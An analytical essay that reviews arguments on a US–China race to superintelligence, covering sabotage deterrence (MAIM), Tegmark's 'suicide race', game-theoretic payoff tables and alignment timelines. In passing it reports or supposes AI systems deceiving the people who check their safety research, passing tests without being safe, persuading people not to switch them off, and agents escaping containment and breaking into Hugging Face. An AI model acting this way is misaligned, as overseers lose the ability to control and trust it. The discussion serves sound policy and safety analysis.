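Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is good evidence that rivals can work together to keep a technology from other countries, but not that a winner can keep it from its main rival.

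A supporter of the project could answer that the American monopoly was weak. The United States had only about fifty bombs in mid-1948, and they didn't help it find Soviet laboratories or invent better weapons. A superintelligence could do both, so four years as the only country with one would be worth far more. This is a fair reply, so the failure of the first monopoly doesn't prove that a second would fail.

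But in other respects the AI case is harder. Soviet spies could steal designs, but Soviet engineers still had to produce the plutonium, which took years. Someone who stole a model's weights would need only enough suitable chips to run it. A superintelligence might also pursue aims of its own, which a bomb doesn't. Before the first test, scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said he would accept a risk of three in a million, and calculations put the risk below that. Nobody can do a similar calculation for superintelligence, and Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a race would tolerate a risk of 10% or more.

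Baruch also offered to eventually place atomic technology under international control. Aschenbrenner would share the benefits of superintelligence but leave control of it with the American-led coalition. China would therefore be giving up more than the Soviet Union refused to give up in 1946, though it would probably have less power to refuse.

### Rivals may attack first

Hendrycks and colleagues think China would never let the project get that far. An American superintelligence would endanger China along with everyone else if the Americans lost control of it, and would put China at their mercy if they kept control. Either way, China's leaders would have a strong reason to stop the project while they still could.

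China could start with espionage. Then insiders or hackers could secretly corrupt the training process, so that the finished model was disappointing and nobody knew why. If that failed, China could openly attack the data centres' cooling systems or power plants and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centres. A huge compound in the American desert would be easy to see from space. Building it underground would take three to five times as long and push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and China could still sabotage it during construction.

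Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Any country that tried to build superintelligence would have to expect others to disable its project. They think this situation already exists, and they want governments to make it safer by agreeing which projects would provoke sabotage, building data centres far from cities and letting inspectors in. The paper therefore argues against the national project and offers an alternative, in which mutual threats delay superintelligence until governments can arrange something better.

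Aschenbrenner also expects strong incentives for a first strike, and wants the government to defend the data centres. However, he would make his offer to China when it was clear that the United States was going to win, which is also when China would have the least to lose by attacking. The offer might remove the motive for an attack, but only if Chinese leaders trusted it when they were most afraid.

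Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that tight security could even make an attack more likely. If China can steal the project's results, it keeps up, and the United States has no lead to use for safety. If it can't, force may be the only way left to stop the project. They see only a few reasons China might not attack. It might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing. It might not realise how far the project had got, which is unlikely for something that uses so much electricity and so many chips. Or it might think it could still win, in which case the race would be too close for the Americans to slow down.

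AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) says that protecting the weights from foreign governments would require a level of security that nobody has achieved. This makes theft look like the more likely outcome.

### Doubts about deterrence by sabotage

Several critics doubt that threats of sabotage would keep the peace. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare these threats with nuclear deterrence, which works because a nuclear attack is unmistakable and retaliation is almost certain to succeed. AI improves gradually, so it is hard to say which advance should trigger sabotage. A government may be unable to see a rival's progress or judge how dangerous it is. Its sabotage could fail, or the rival could rebuild. A Chinese threat might also be a bluff, because the US nuclear strategy of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently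 damaging cyberattack, and Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that critics are wrong to judge sabotage by the standards of nuclear deterrence. Sabotage prevents a danger from developing, as in the efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack after it happens. Sabotage therefore doesn't require weapons that can survive a first strike, and it works even if nobody knows who was responsible. They would treat fully automated AI research as the danger sign. They say most forecasts put the time from there to superintelligence at months or years, which leaves time to act, although another critic, David Abecassis, thinks it might take only days or weeks. They also think a vague threat can work. The United States has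 never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and no one has taken down its power grid with a cyberattack.

Anthropic's experience supports the critics' doubts that rivals could tell when to act. AI has sped up research there severalfold while people remain in charge, so full automation may arrive gradually, with no clear date. A Chinese intelligence agency might follow the process by spying, but it could also badly misjudge the timing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* discusses this weakness, and MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies a related assumption, that governments can both detect and interrupt some level of progress before anyone builds AI smarter than people.

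Researchers at RAND raise a different problem: a country that gives up its AI project to avoid sabotage loses about as much as it would if the sabotage succeeded, so it may as well continue and hope the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still push developers away from the riskiest methods and make them spend money on defences. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to delay superintelligence, but in making it they partly give up the claim that sabotage would deter anyone from trying to build it.

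Even if sabotage is a poor foundation for peace, it could still ruin a national project that depends on its lead, since one or two successful attacks might delay it by several months. Wildeford and Delaney write that instead of accepting the standoff, the United States could threaten massive retaliation, harden its data centres and hide its progress, which would keep outright victory possible. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than a world in which countries sabotage each other without agreed limits. Hiding progress would also leave outsiders knowing less about how safe the project was, a drawback for anyone who mainly fears loss of control.

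### Who restrains the winner

Katzke and Futerman warn that the project itself could lead to an AI-enabled coup. A superintelligence that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat any opposition at home, so winning the race could end democracy in the United States, even if the aim was to protect it from China.

Aschenbrenner replies that private control would be worse. He points out that the American armed forces could already seize power, and that courts, laws, elections and generals who would refuse illegal orders have long prevented it. But companies' own arrangements for restraining their leaders collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He wants Congress to oversee the project and suggests that the Senate confirm its senior officials. The Manhattan Project had no such oversight, and its leaders kept it secret even from the vice-president.

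This is a good argument against leaving superintelligence to a chief executive, but it conflicts with his own account of dictatorship. Like Amodei, he fears that a dictator's robot army would obey every order. An American robot army would also obey illegal orders unless its developers had trained it to refuse them. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence would need to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions. Training it to obey would then not be enough, and deciding whose orders it should refuse would take public debate, which is hard to hold during a fast and secret project.

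Aschenbrenner hopes that allies would provide another check, but the Quebec Agreement of 1943 is a discouraging model. In 1946, Congress passed a law that ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain, and Britain had to build its own bomb. Under enforced nonproliferation, an ally that fell out with Washington would not have that option.

### Whether the race defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman accept the racers' main assumptions, that superintelligence would bring decisive military power and that governments know it, but argue that these are reasons not to race. The greater the military advantage, the stronger a rival's reason to attack, and the more power the winner would have at home. Their most original argument is about loss of control. A system would have to improve extremely fast to overwhelm every rival before any could react, which would leave the least time to align it. Slower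 improvement would leave more time for alignment, but rivals could catch up or intervene, and nobody would gain decisive power.

Aschenbrenner's way around this is a two-year lead, which might be long enough for the project to achieve both safety and dominance. With a lead of months, it is hard to see how it could do both. He could also reply that all three dangers exist if China races alone, and that an American project at least gives democracies a chance. That reply is strong if China is certain to race.

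Katzke and Futerman think each government would rather hold back as long as the other does, so the two mainly need enough trust and inspection to be confident of each other. Aschenbrenner thinks either would cheat because the prize is so large. Who is right depends partly on how likely each government thinks it is to keep control of a superintelligence. A government that was confident of keeping control might well break an agreement its rival was keeping, while one that expected to lose control would gain nothing by cheating. Katzke and Futerman deliberately give no estimate of the risk of losing control.

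## The argument that a race is lost whoever finishes first

Unlike Katzke and Futerman, Max Tegmark takes a position on the risk of losing control. In *The Hopium Wars: the AGI Entente Delusion* (2024), a reply to Amodei's entente proposal, he argues that a race would very probably end in loss of control, so the United States would gain nothing by winning it.

### Tegmark's argument

The argument has four premises:

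1. AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to align or control it.
2. If the West races to build it, China almost certainly will too.
3. Both will then cut corners on safety in order to win.
4. An AI that escapes control harms both countries, whoever built it.

Tegmark writes about AGI rather than superintelligence, but his main worry is an AGI that starts near human level and then improves itself far beyond it. His argument doesn't depend on when AGI will arrive, only on its arriving before the means to control it. He points out that engineers found it easier to build flying machines than mechanical birds, and thinks developers have likewise found it easier to build thinking machines than to understand brains. Most alignment work, he says, trains models not to say bad things rather than not to want bad things. Researchers can't yet properly define or measure a language model's goals.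 They know even less about aligning systems that combine such models with memory, databases and other software.

Some of this is out of date. Anthropic's constitution, for example, is an attempt to shape a model's goals. But Tegmark also challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for aligning or controlling AGI, and almost two years later Hubinger said there was still no plan for superintelligence. Tegmark doesn't accept that a company might be keeping its plan secret from competitors, because a company that lost the race would much rather have the winner's AI under control, and so would have a strong reason to share the plan.

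Several readers of the essay offered their own plans. One suggested training a system on large amounts of artificial data that illustrate human values, before it becomes capable enough to fool its evaluators. Tegmark replied that the proposal lacked the numerical limit on risk that regulators require for aircraft and nuclear reactors. The reader thought formal proofs of safety were unrealistic for AGI and preferred to combine several imperfect safeguards. So they partly disagree about what would count as a solution. If layered safeguards cut the risk of catastrophe to 1%, Tegmark would still reject it, but a supporter of the entente might accept it to stay ahead of China.

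The premise about cutting corners matters most if alignment is difficult but possible, because a race could then cause a disaster that patient work would have prevented. Amodei and Aschenbrenner agree with Tegmark that an uncontrolled AI would threaten everyone, but disagree with him mainly about whether developers can learn to control AI in time.

### Arms races and suicide races

Tegmark distinguishes an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser, from a suicide race, in which both lose massively if either one finishes. The tables below illustrate the difference. In each cell, the first number is the result for the United States and the second is for China. Higher numbers are better. A country that "races" continues until it has built superintelligence.

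An arms race:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A suicide race:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **US races** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the arms race, the United States does better by racing, whatever China does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if China races. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by holding back together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

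In the suicide race, racing never helps. If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 3 by also holding back and 0 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 either way. An American government that believed this table would have no reason to race, even if it didn't trust China at all.

The zeros are correct only if whoever finishes is certain to lose control. If a winner might keep control, winning is worth something and the situation moves back towards an arms race. Katzke and Futerman's "trust dilemma", in which each country holds back only if it expects the other to, lies between these two cases. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal model in which pausing becomes each state's best choice once the harm from losing control is great enough.

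In the suicide-race table, the United States also has no reason to hold back if China is certain to race, because the result is 0 either way. To argue for restraint even then, Tegmark would have to add the claim that a second racer makes things worse, perhaps by bringing the disaster forward or leaving less time for safety work. That seems likely, given how competition discourages testing.

### Why it might not matter who builds it

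Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), go further than Tegmark. In the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that it makes no difference whether "good guys" or "bad guys" build superintelligence, because an AI doesn't simply take on the preferences of the people around it, and present methods don't produce AI that does what its operators intend.

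They compare AI developers unfavourably with the operators of the Chernobyl nuclear reactor. Scientists understood how that reactor worked, and its operators neglected safety manuals that more conscientious operators could have followed. Nobody understands the inside of AI systems well enough to write such manuals, so good intentions don't help AI developers much.

On this view, even a careful American company with no competitors would fail if it used today's methods. A lead would be useful only for inventing better methods, and Yudkowsky and Soares think today's AI engineers are very far from being able to do that.

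Their estimate that developers have "almost no chance of success" is much more pessimistic than the usual view among AI researchers. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) cites a survey of thousands of them in which the median chance of extinction or something similarly bad was 5 to 10%, depending on the wording, and the average was 15 to 20%. Those are guesses, and the majority may be wrong. But if the median estimate is about right, the winner would probably keep control, and it would matter a great deal who won.

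### Restraint out of self-interest

Tegmark thinks the United States and China would each give up AGI out of self-interest, without the deal that people often assume is necessary. The Chinese Communist Party would not want to lose power to an uncontrollable machine built by a Chinese company, and the American government has the same interest in stopping American companies. Once both governments had stopped their own companies, they would want to stop everyone else, so they would align their safety rules and jointly press other countries to adopt them. Tegmark calls the result a "detente". He thinks it hasn't happened yet because leaders don't understand the payoffs, and he blames a well-funded disinformation campaign that he compares with the tobacco industry's.

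One commenter on the essay objected that leaders might accept some chance of losing control if the alternative was the other side taking over. Either government could also impose strict standards on consumer products while secretly building AGI for its armed forces. The commenter concluded that Tegmark's plan needs either international cooperation, so that each side can trust the other to apply its rules everywhere, or a shared belief that AGI is very likely to be uncontrollable.

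This objection is mostly right. A government that was sure the suicide-race table was right would stop without a promise from its rival, but stopping wouldn't save it if the rival kept going. Self-interest can replace trust only if both governments are convinced of the danger, and a government that is merely worried will still want to inspect the other's data centres.

### Tool AI

Tegmark wants countries to go "full steam ahead" with tool AI, which he defines as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. His examples include self-driving cars, AI for medical research, and the military AI of 2024, since commanders don't want to lose control of their weapons. He believes such tools could provide almost everything people now hope for from AI. If AGI then takes another couple of decades, he thinks it will be worth the wait.

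Each country would set safety standards for AI as it does for drugs and aircraft, with stricter rules for more dangerous products. Developers would have to show that a system was safe before selling it. Tegmark wants a numerical guarantee for AGI, and notes that the accepted risk of a meltdown at a nuclear reactor is below 0.0001% a year. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is roughly 1% a year, or ten thousand times as high. Until a developer met the standard, it could not sell AGI, just as a company cannot sell an unapproved drug. The rules would also cover development, as they do for research that could cause a pandemic. Companies would still have a reason to work on alignment, because the first to succeed could make enormous profits.

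Commenters objected that "tool" usually suggests something like a hammer, which does nothing on its own, while Tegmark's definition would include an independent agent as long as people could control it. One reader concluded that he had renamed safe AI and was telling people to "build AI safely". His plan does go further than that, because it would shift the burden of proof from regulators to companies. That would be a big legal change, but engineers would still have to work out how to build a controllable system.

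Another commenter warned that a perfectly obedient assistant could help its user write a dangerous AI. Tegmark agreed that the standards would have to ban unrestricted "superassistants" while allowing more limited ones. A third asked what would happen to o1, an OpenAI model released shortly before the essay, since nobody could give a confident numerical guarantee for it or its successors. This problem has grown since 2024, now that companies sell AI agents. It is hard to see how OpenAI could have given such a guarantee for the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The standards would either be looser than those for reactors or ban many of the products that companies are most eager to sell. Such a ban might still be wise, but it would be a much greater sacrifice than "full steam ahead" suggests.

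A limit of the kind Tegmark proposes might also not last as long as he hopes. One reader expected better algorithms and hardware to make self-improving AGI possible in small data centres, and eventually on home computers, within about ten years. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary people's machines to enforce the limit. Even so, it might gain a lot of time for alignment research.

### Three ways to lose

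In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also oppose a race, but they are less certain than Tegmark that it would end in loss of control. They argue that a country that races may lose the race, provoke a war, or lose control to AI.

At most one country can win, and it might not be the United States. This counts against the argument that the United States should race because a Chinese victory would be terrible. If an American sprint caused a Chinese one, the United States could lose a race that would not otherwise have happened.

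A race could lead to war even if neither side deliberately attacked the other's data centres. Faster weapons leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a state that was falling behind might let AI decide when to launch its nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system was an early step towards automatic launch. Governments also can't count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so two countries could go to war, each expecting to win. One might not know that hackers had already disabled some of its defences.

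Rendall and colleagues doubt that a government would knowingly risk nuclear war over superintelligence while its leaders regarded it as science fiction. They also point out that the same disbelief makes leaders underestimate the danger of losing control. Persuading a government to take superintelligence seriously would therefore give it more reason to be careful with its own projects, but also more reason to attack a rival's.

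In the third case, AI escapes human control. A race takes time and money away from alignment, encourages secrecy, and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on safety. It may also let the least cautious developer decide for everyone. If ten developers each judge whether a system is safe enough to build, and nine decide it isn't, the tenth can still build it. This problem, known as the unilateralist's curse, gets worse as more developers come close to superintelligence.

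Rendall and colleagues also doubt Aschenbrenner's assumption that Washington would use a victory to set up an international safety regime. They say the Trump administration has sought global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

The paper's case against racing holds even if Tegmark is too pessimistic about alignment, because racing would still risk defeat or war. But a government might accept those risks if it thought China would race anyway.

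### Whether Beijing is racing to superintelligence

Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. They don't yet see as much secrecy and control of technology as in the nuclear arms race, and they say China's public statements and behaviour don't obviously suggest that it wants to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance comes almost entirely from people and organisations linked to the United States. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if politicians believe this story. The American government hasn't consistently acted as if it were in such a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

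This is reasonable evidence that China has no open national project like the one Aschenbrenner wants for the United States. It is weaker evidence against a secret project, which would not show up in public statements. Chinese companies may also be racing without their government. Roussel and colleagues mention that Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. The government could benefit from that work, or take it over later, without sharing Wu's ambition.

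If Beijing isn't racing yet, Tegmark's warning becomes more persuasive, because an American race could create the competition it was meant to win. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, an essay on the website Gwern.net, makes this point. The United States could quite easily reach AGI a year or two before China if China weren't trying, but its win would then prompt China to start, and supporters of a race would need a plan for the time before China caught up. A supporter could reply that an easy win is the best kind because it leaves the most time for safety work, but that works only if China doesn't start racing while the United States pours money into the project.

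### Studying a dangerous system in the laboratory

One reply to Tegmark is that building an AGI is different from releasing it. A commenter described how this might look to a developer who expects to keep the system in a laboratory. The team would build it, measure how dangerous it was, test ways of controlling it, and release it only once they were confident. Their government could also use the results to decide what treaties and enforcement it needed. Such a developer wouldn't see the race as suicidal. Warnings might even backfire, because the more dangerous the technology sounded, the more the developer would want a system to study before an enemy had one, unless someone could show that it would escape even from the laboratory.

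This reply is serious because researchers do learn things from real systems that they can't learn by speculating. If containment works, reaching the finish line isn't necessarily fatal, and the zeros in the suicide-race table are too low. But the record so far is not reassuring, since the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had already escaped containment and were far from superintelligent. Rendall and colleagues add that people couldn't count on switching off a superintelligence, because it might persuade them to leave it on.

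The commenter was also worried, and expected systems capable of escaping to appear before developers had good enough security. He suggested starting with very strict controls, such as running the AI slowly and adding noise to its calculations, and relaxing them gradually as tests went well. Another reader thought developers would reject such burdensome controls. They would be especially likely to reject them in a race, when a rival might overtake them during months of slow testing. Containment is therefore a better argument for studying advanced AI under an agreement, with plenty of time, than for trying to build it first.

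### A rival that does not believe in the danger

If Tegmark is right about the risk but China's leaders think he is wrong, they would believe they were in an arms race and carry on, and American restraint alone would not prevent the disaster. A commenter asked Tegmark what the United States should do if there were compelling evidence that China was determined to build AGI as fast as possible, with worse safety plans than America's. The commenter saw no options except trying to build it first or hoping that China changed its mind.

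Tegmark replied that each government would refrain out of self-interest once it understood the situation. This doesn't really answer the question, because the commenter had imagined a government that did not understand it. But racing would not solve the problem either, because if American developers can't control AGI, getting there first only means the disaster begins in the United States. Racing makes sense in this case only if Americans have a substantially better chance of keeping control, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny.

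Another option is to change what the rival believes or knows. Smith argues that people worried about AI need to make both China and sceptics at home "properly scared". Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing alignment research, since no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. It could share alignment research with China in the same way, even if China promised nothing in return. However, alignment methods that also made AI more useful could help China catch up, so the decision to share them would not always be as easy as it was with permissive action links.

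### Whether tyranny would be as bad as extinction

Some people accept that a race could kill everyone but consider permanent dictatorship nearly as bad, and perhaps more likely. Tegmark replied to one of them that it would still be crazy to build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it. He argued that the two countries could instead keep improving their controllable tools, while nuclear weapons continued to deter each from trying to conquer the other. This answer relies on China making the same choice, and on deterrence still working once very powerful military tools exist, which Amodei thinks it might not.

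Another commenter turned the point that a dictator needs AI that obeys into a formula:

P(permanent tyranny) = P(tyranny, if people keep control) × P(people keep control)

If people have only a 10% chance of keeping control, the chance of this kind of tyranny can't be higher than 10%, however ruthless the winner is.

*Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, questions whether the winner would matter so much even if AI stayed aligned. It suggests that Xi Jinping put Uyghurs in camps because he feared a revolt, and that a ruler with overwhelming technology would have nothing to fear. Amodei draws the opposite conclusion, because a ruler whom nobody can overthrow can stay in power forever. The essay's argument is plausible for a ruler who represses people only out of fear, but much less comforting if he also does it out of ideology. According to the essay, it would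 still be better for the good side to win if there has to be a race.

How bad tyranny would be matters most when China is sure to race and control is uncertain. China might, for example, have a 50% chance of losing control if it races alone, and otherwise rule the world. If the United States joins in, the extra haste might raise the chance of losing control to 60%, with the United States winning in 30% of cases and China in 10%. An American race would then add 10 percentage points to the risk of extinction and take 40 off the risk of Chinese rule, which is worthwhile for anyone who thinks Chinese rule would be more than a quarter as bad as extinction. But if the chance of losing control is 98% when China races alone and 99% when both do, an American race makes almost no difference, even to someone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad.

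## How alignment difficulty and the size of the lead change the best choice

A government deciding whether to race also has to consider seeking a joint limit, which might hold or collapse. The calculation below compares the two options using hypothetical numbers, which are useful mainly for showing which beliefs change the best choice.

### A worked comparison

Suppose an American government values a democratic win at 1, an authoritarian win at 0.2 and loss of control at 0. A shared outcome, in which both countries benefit from AI that people control, is worth 0.8. Racing is then worth:

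q × (w + 0.2 × (1 − w))

Here q is the chance that alignment succeeds at the pace of a race, and w is the chance that democracies win. Seeking a deal is worth:

s × 0.8 × q_c + (1 − s) × q_f × (w_f + 0.2 × (1 − w_f))

In the table, s is the chance that the deal holds, and q_c is the chance that alignment succeeds if it does. If the deal fails, the race resumes, with a chance q_f that alignment succeeds and a chance w_f that a democracy wins. The table uses 0.8 for w and 0.6 for w_f. The second value is lower because a country that had held back for a failed deal would probably have lost some of its lead.

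| | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of alignment in a race (q) | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of alignment if the deal holds (q_c) | 95% | 60% |
| Chance of alignment if the deal fails (q_f) | 85% | 8% |
| Value of racing | 0.756 | 0.084 |
| Value of a deal that holds | 0.760 | 0.480 |
| Value of a deal that fails | 0.578 | 0.054 |
| Chance of holding that a deal needs to match racing | 98% | 7% |

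If alignment is easy, a deal that holds is only 0.004 better than racing, while one that fails is 0.178 worse, so the government should negotiate only if it is almost certain the deal will hold. If alignment is hard, a deal that holds is 0.396 better than racing, and one that fails is only 0.030 worse because racing is worth little in that case. So if two people both give a deal with China a 30% chance of holding, the one who thinks alignment is easy should race and the one who thinks it is hard should negotiate.

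The 7% figure assumes the deal raises the chance of alignment from 10% to 60%, which may be too optimistic. But a deal with a 50% chance of holding would only have to raise it to about 14% to match racing. If extra time didn't help, even a deal certain to hold would have a value of 0.080, slightly less than racing.

### How bad an authoritarian win is

Changing only the value of an authoritarian win has a large effect when alignment is easy and very little effect when it is hard. A negative value means the government considers authoritarian rule worse than loss of control.

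| Value of an authoritarian win | Chance a deal needs if alignment is easy | Chance a deal needs if alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 63% | 9% |
| 0 | 84% | 7% |
| 0.2 | 98% | 7% |
| 0.5 | No deal is good enough | 6% |

In the easy case, the worse an authoritarian win would be, the better the deal looks, because a race still gives the authoritarian side a 20% chance of winning and a deal that holds removes that chance. This may seem backwards, since people who fear Chinese rule often want to race.

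People who fear the Chinese government most might also dislike a deal that leaves it in power. If they value the shared outcome at 0.6 instead of 0.8, no deal can beat racing when alignment is easy. When alignment is hard, a deal needs only about a 10% chance of holding to be the better choice.

The best choice also depends on how much the United States would lose if negotiations failed. If it would lose none of its lead or its safety work, seeking a deal would be worthwhile even in the easy case, though only barely.

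### The lead and the safety delay

How likely alignment is to succeed in a race depends partly on the safety delay, the extra time a developer needs to do the safety work. Suppose the United States leads China by six months. If the delay is three months, the United States can finish the work and still be three months ahead. If the delay is 24 months, it will have done only a quarter of the work when China catches up. It then has to use a system it doesn't trust, let China go first, or persuade China to wait. Letting China go first would be safe only if China did the remaining 18 months of work itself.

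A longer lead helps only if it covers the delay needed for safety work. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic thinks democracies could secure would easily cover a three-month delay, but would cover a 24-month delay only at the top of that range. The "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain for safety work might also be too short.

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates how much time for safety work different levels of political will would provide. Strong international cooperation might provide ten years, and the US government acting alone might provide one to three. A leading company relying on its own lead might have two to nine months. The current American lead over China is about as long as such a company's lead.

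Aschenbrenner would handle a short lead by having AI do much of the safety research. If AI made that research four times as fast, 24 months of work would fit into a six-month lead. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a draft plan based partly on this idea, for a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months. The company would keep developing more capable AI until its systems could automate both AI research and safety research. It would then pause and spend most of its lead making those systems trustworthy enough to take over the research from people. It would save the rest because the systems would still need time to align more capable successors before a competitor overtook the company.

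Pausing late produces more safety research per month, but by then the AI systems doing the research may be able to deceive the people who check it. According to the roadmap, takeover by misaligned AI is arguably still the most likely outcome of the plan, even though the plan assumes the leading company is willing to slow down for several months.

The roadmap also describes a case in which the United States could take extra time for safety early on and lose almost none of its lead. If American companies have poor security and China advances mainly by copying their models and algorithms, China will slow down when those companies do. The size of the lead is then a poor guide to how fast China could move alone.

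### When nobody knows the delay

Nobody knows how long the safety delay is, and this uncertainty matters more than a few extra months of lead. Suppose a government thinks the delay is equally likely to be three months or 24 months. A six-month lead gives it a 50% chance of having enough time. A 12-month lead gives it the same chance, because it is still too short for the longer delay. Learning the true delay would be more useful, since a government that knew it needed 24 months could start negotiating while it still had a lead to bargain with.

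It might not learn this in time. After three months of work, a safe system and one that had merely learned to pass its tests could look the same. The developers would also be under pressure to believe their system was safe, because a rival would be only three months behind. If they discovered the problem in the fifth month, there would be almost no time left to reach an agreement with China and set up inspections.

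If the two cases in the first table are equally likely, racing is worth 0.42 on average, a deal that holds is worth 0.62, and a deal that fails is worth 0.316. The deal then needs a 34% chance of holding to be the better choice, far below the midpoint between the 98% and 7% needed in the separate cases. This is because the gain from a deal that holds when alignment is hard is more than twice the loss from a deal that fails when alignment is easy. Someone who gives a deal even odds of holding should seek one if they think there is at least a 32% chance that alignment is hard.

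### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

So far the calculation has treated China's behaviour as chance, but China is making its own choice and trying to predict America's. People who think a deal is hopeless often call the race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does.

A stag hunt is more hopeful. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Neither wants to abandon the stag while the other is still helping, but a hunter who expects the other to leave should go after a rabbit too. Both hunting the stag and both chasing rabbits are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither hunter gains by changing course alone. Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma has this structure.

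*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher, works out when each of the two games describes the race. It is a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them and threaten to retaliate, but can't retaliate once its rival has a working superintelligence. Ash concluded that the logic of deterrence would fail unless the chance of doom was well above 50%.

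In the post's model, both countries get 0 if neither builds superintelligence. If one builds it safely, the winner gains W and the loser loses the same amount. If the winner loses control, both get D, a large negative number. When both build, each has an equal chance of finishing first. Let p be the chance that the winner loses control. A country whose rival has stopped can also stop and get 0, or build alone and expect:

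(1 − p) × W + p × D

Building alone stops being worthwhile when p reaches W / (W + |D|), where |D| is the size of the loss. This threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, 1% if it is 99 times as bad, and 50% or more only if doom is no worse than winning is good. The table gives one country's expected results with W at 1 and D at −9.

| | 5% chance of losing control | 20% chance of losing control |
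|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 | 0 |
| It builds and the rival stops | 0.5 | −1 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| It stops and the rival builds | −1.4 | −2.6 |

At 5%, this is a prisoner's dilemma, because building is better whatever the rival does. At 20%, it is a stag hunt, because stopping is best if the rival stops, but a country that expects its rival to build should still build.

The higher the risk, the less sure each country needs to be that the other will stop. With these payoffs, a country facing an 11% risk, just after the game changes, should stop only if it thinks its rival is at least 90% likely to stop. That threshold falls to 44% at a 20% risk and to 11% at a 50% risk. Verification therefore matters most when the danger is serious but not overwhelming.

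The post is right that making defeat worse never turns the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, because a country can't lose to a rival that has stopped. But fear of defeat still makes a deal harder. If losing were five times as bad, a country facing a 20% risk would stop only if it were at least 71% sure its rival would too.

A commenter questioned whether the gain from winning is so much smaller than the loss from doom. A leader who hoped that superintelligence would cure ageing might see winning as the difference between dying and living almost indefinitely. That leader might keep building even if the risk of doom were much higher than 10% and the country as a whole would be better off stopping.

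Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, reach a similar conclusion about AGI. Their countries choose between developing it normally and hurrying, which creates a shared risk with a cost of c. The country that gets there first receives A, and the other receives B. A country that develops normally while its rival hurries has a chance x of coming first, which is less than a half. They face a prisoner's dilemma if:

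(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains by hurrying when its rival doesn't. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25%, it gains 2. If the harm from the shared risk is greater than 2, restraint becomes stable, provided each country can tell what the other is doing.

Abraham and colleagues also model a version in which the countries choose again each round and earn money from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. Restraint can then survive even in a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that hurries may lose years of profitable cooperation. Restraint is easiest to sustain when AGI is unlikely in any given round. If both countries think AGI is imminent, they have little future cooperation to lose, so a deal might last better if they make it early. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that accumulating existential risks could also create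 conditions for cooperation.

### Why a leader cuts corners

A country that decides to race must also decide how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A team gets 1 if it builds AI safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds AI safely, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

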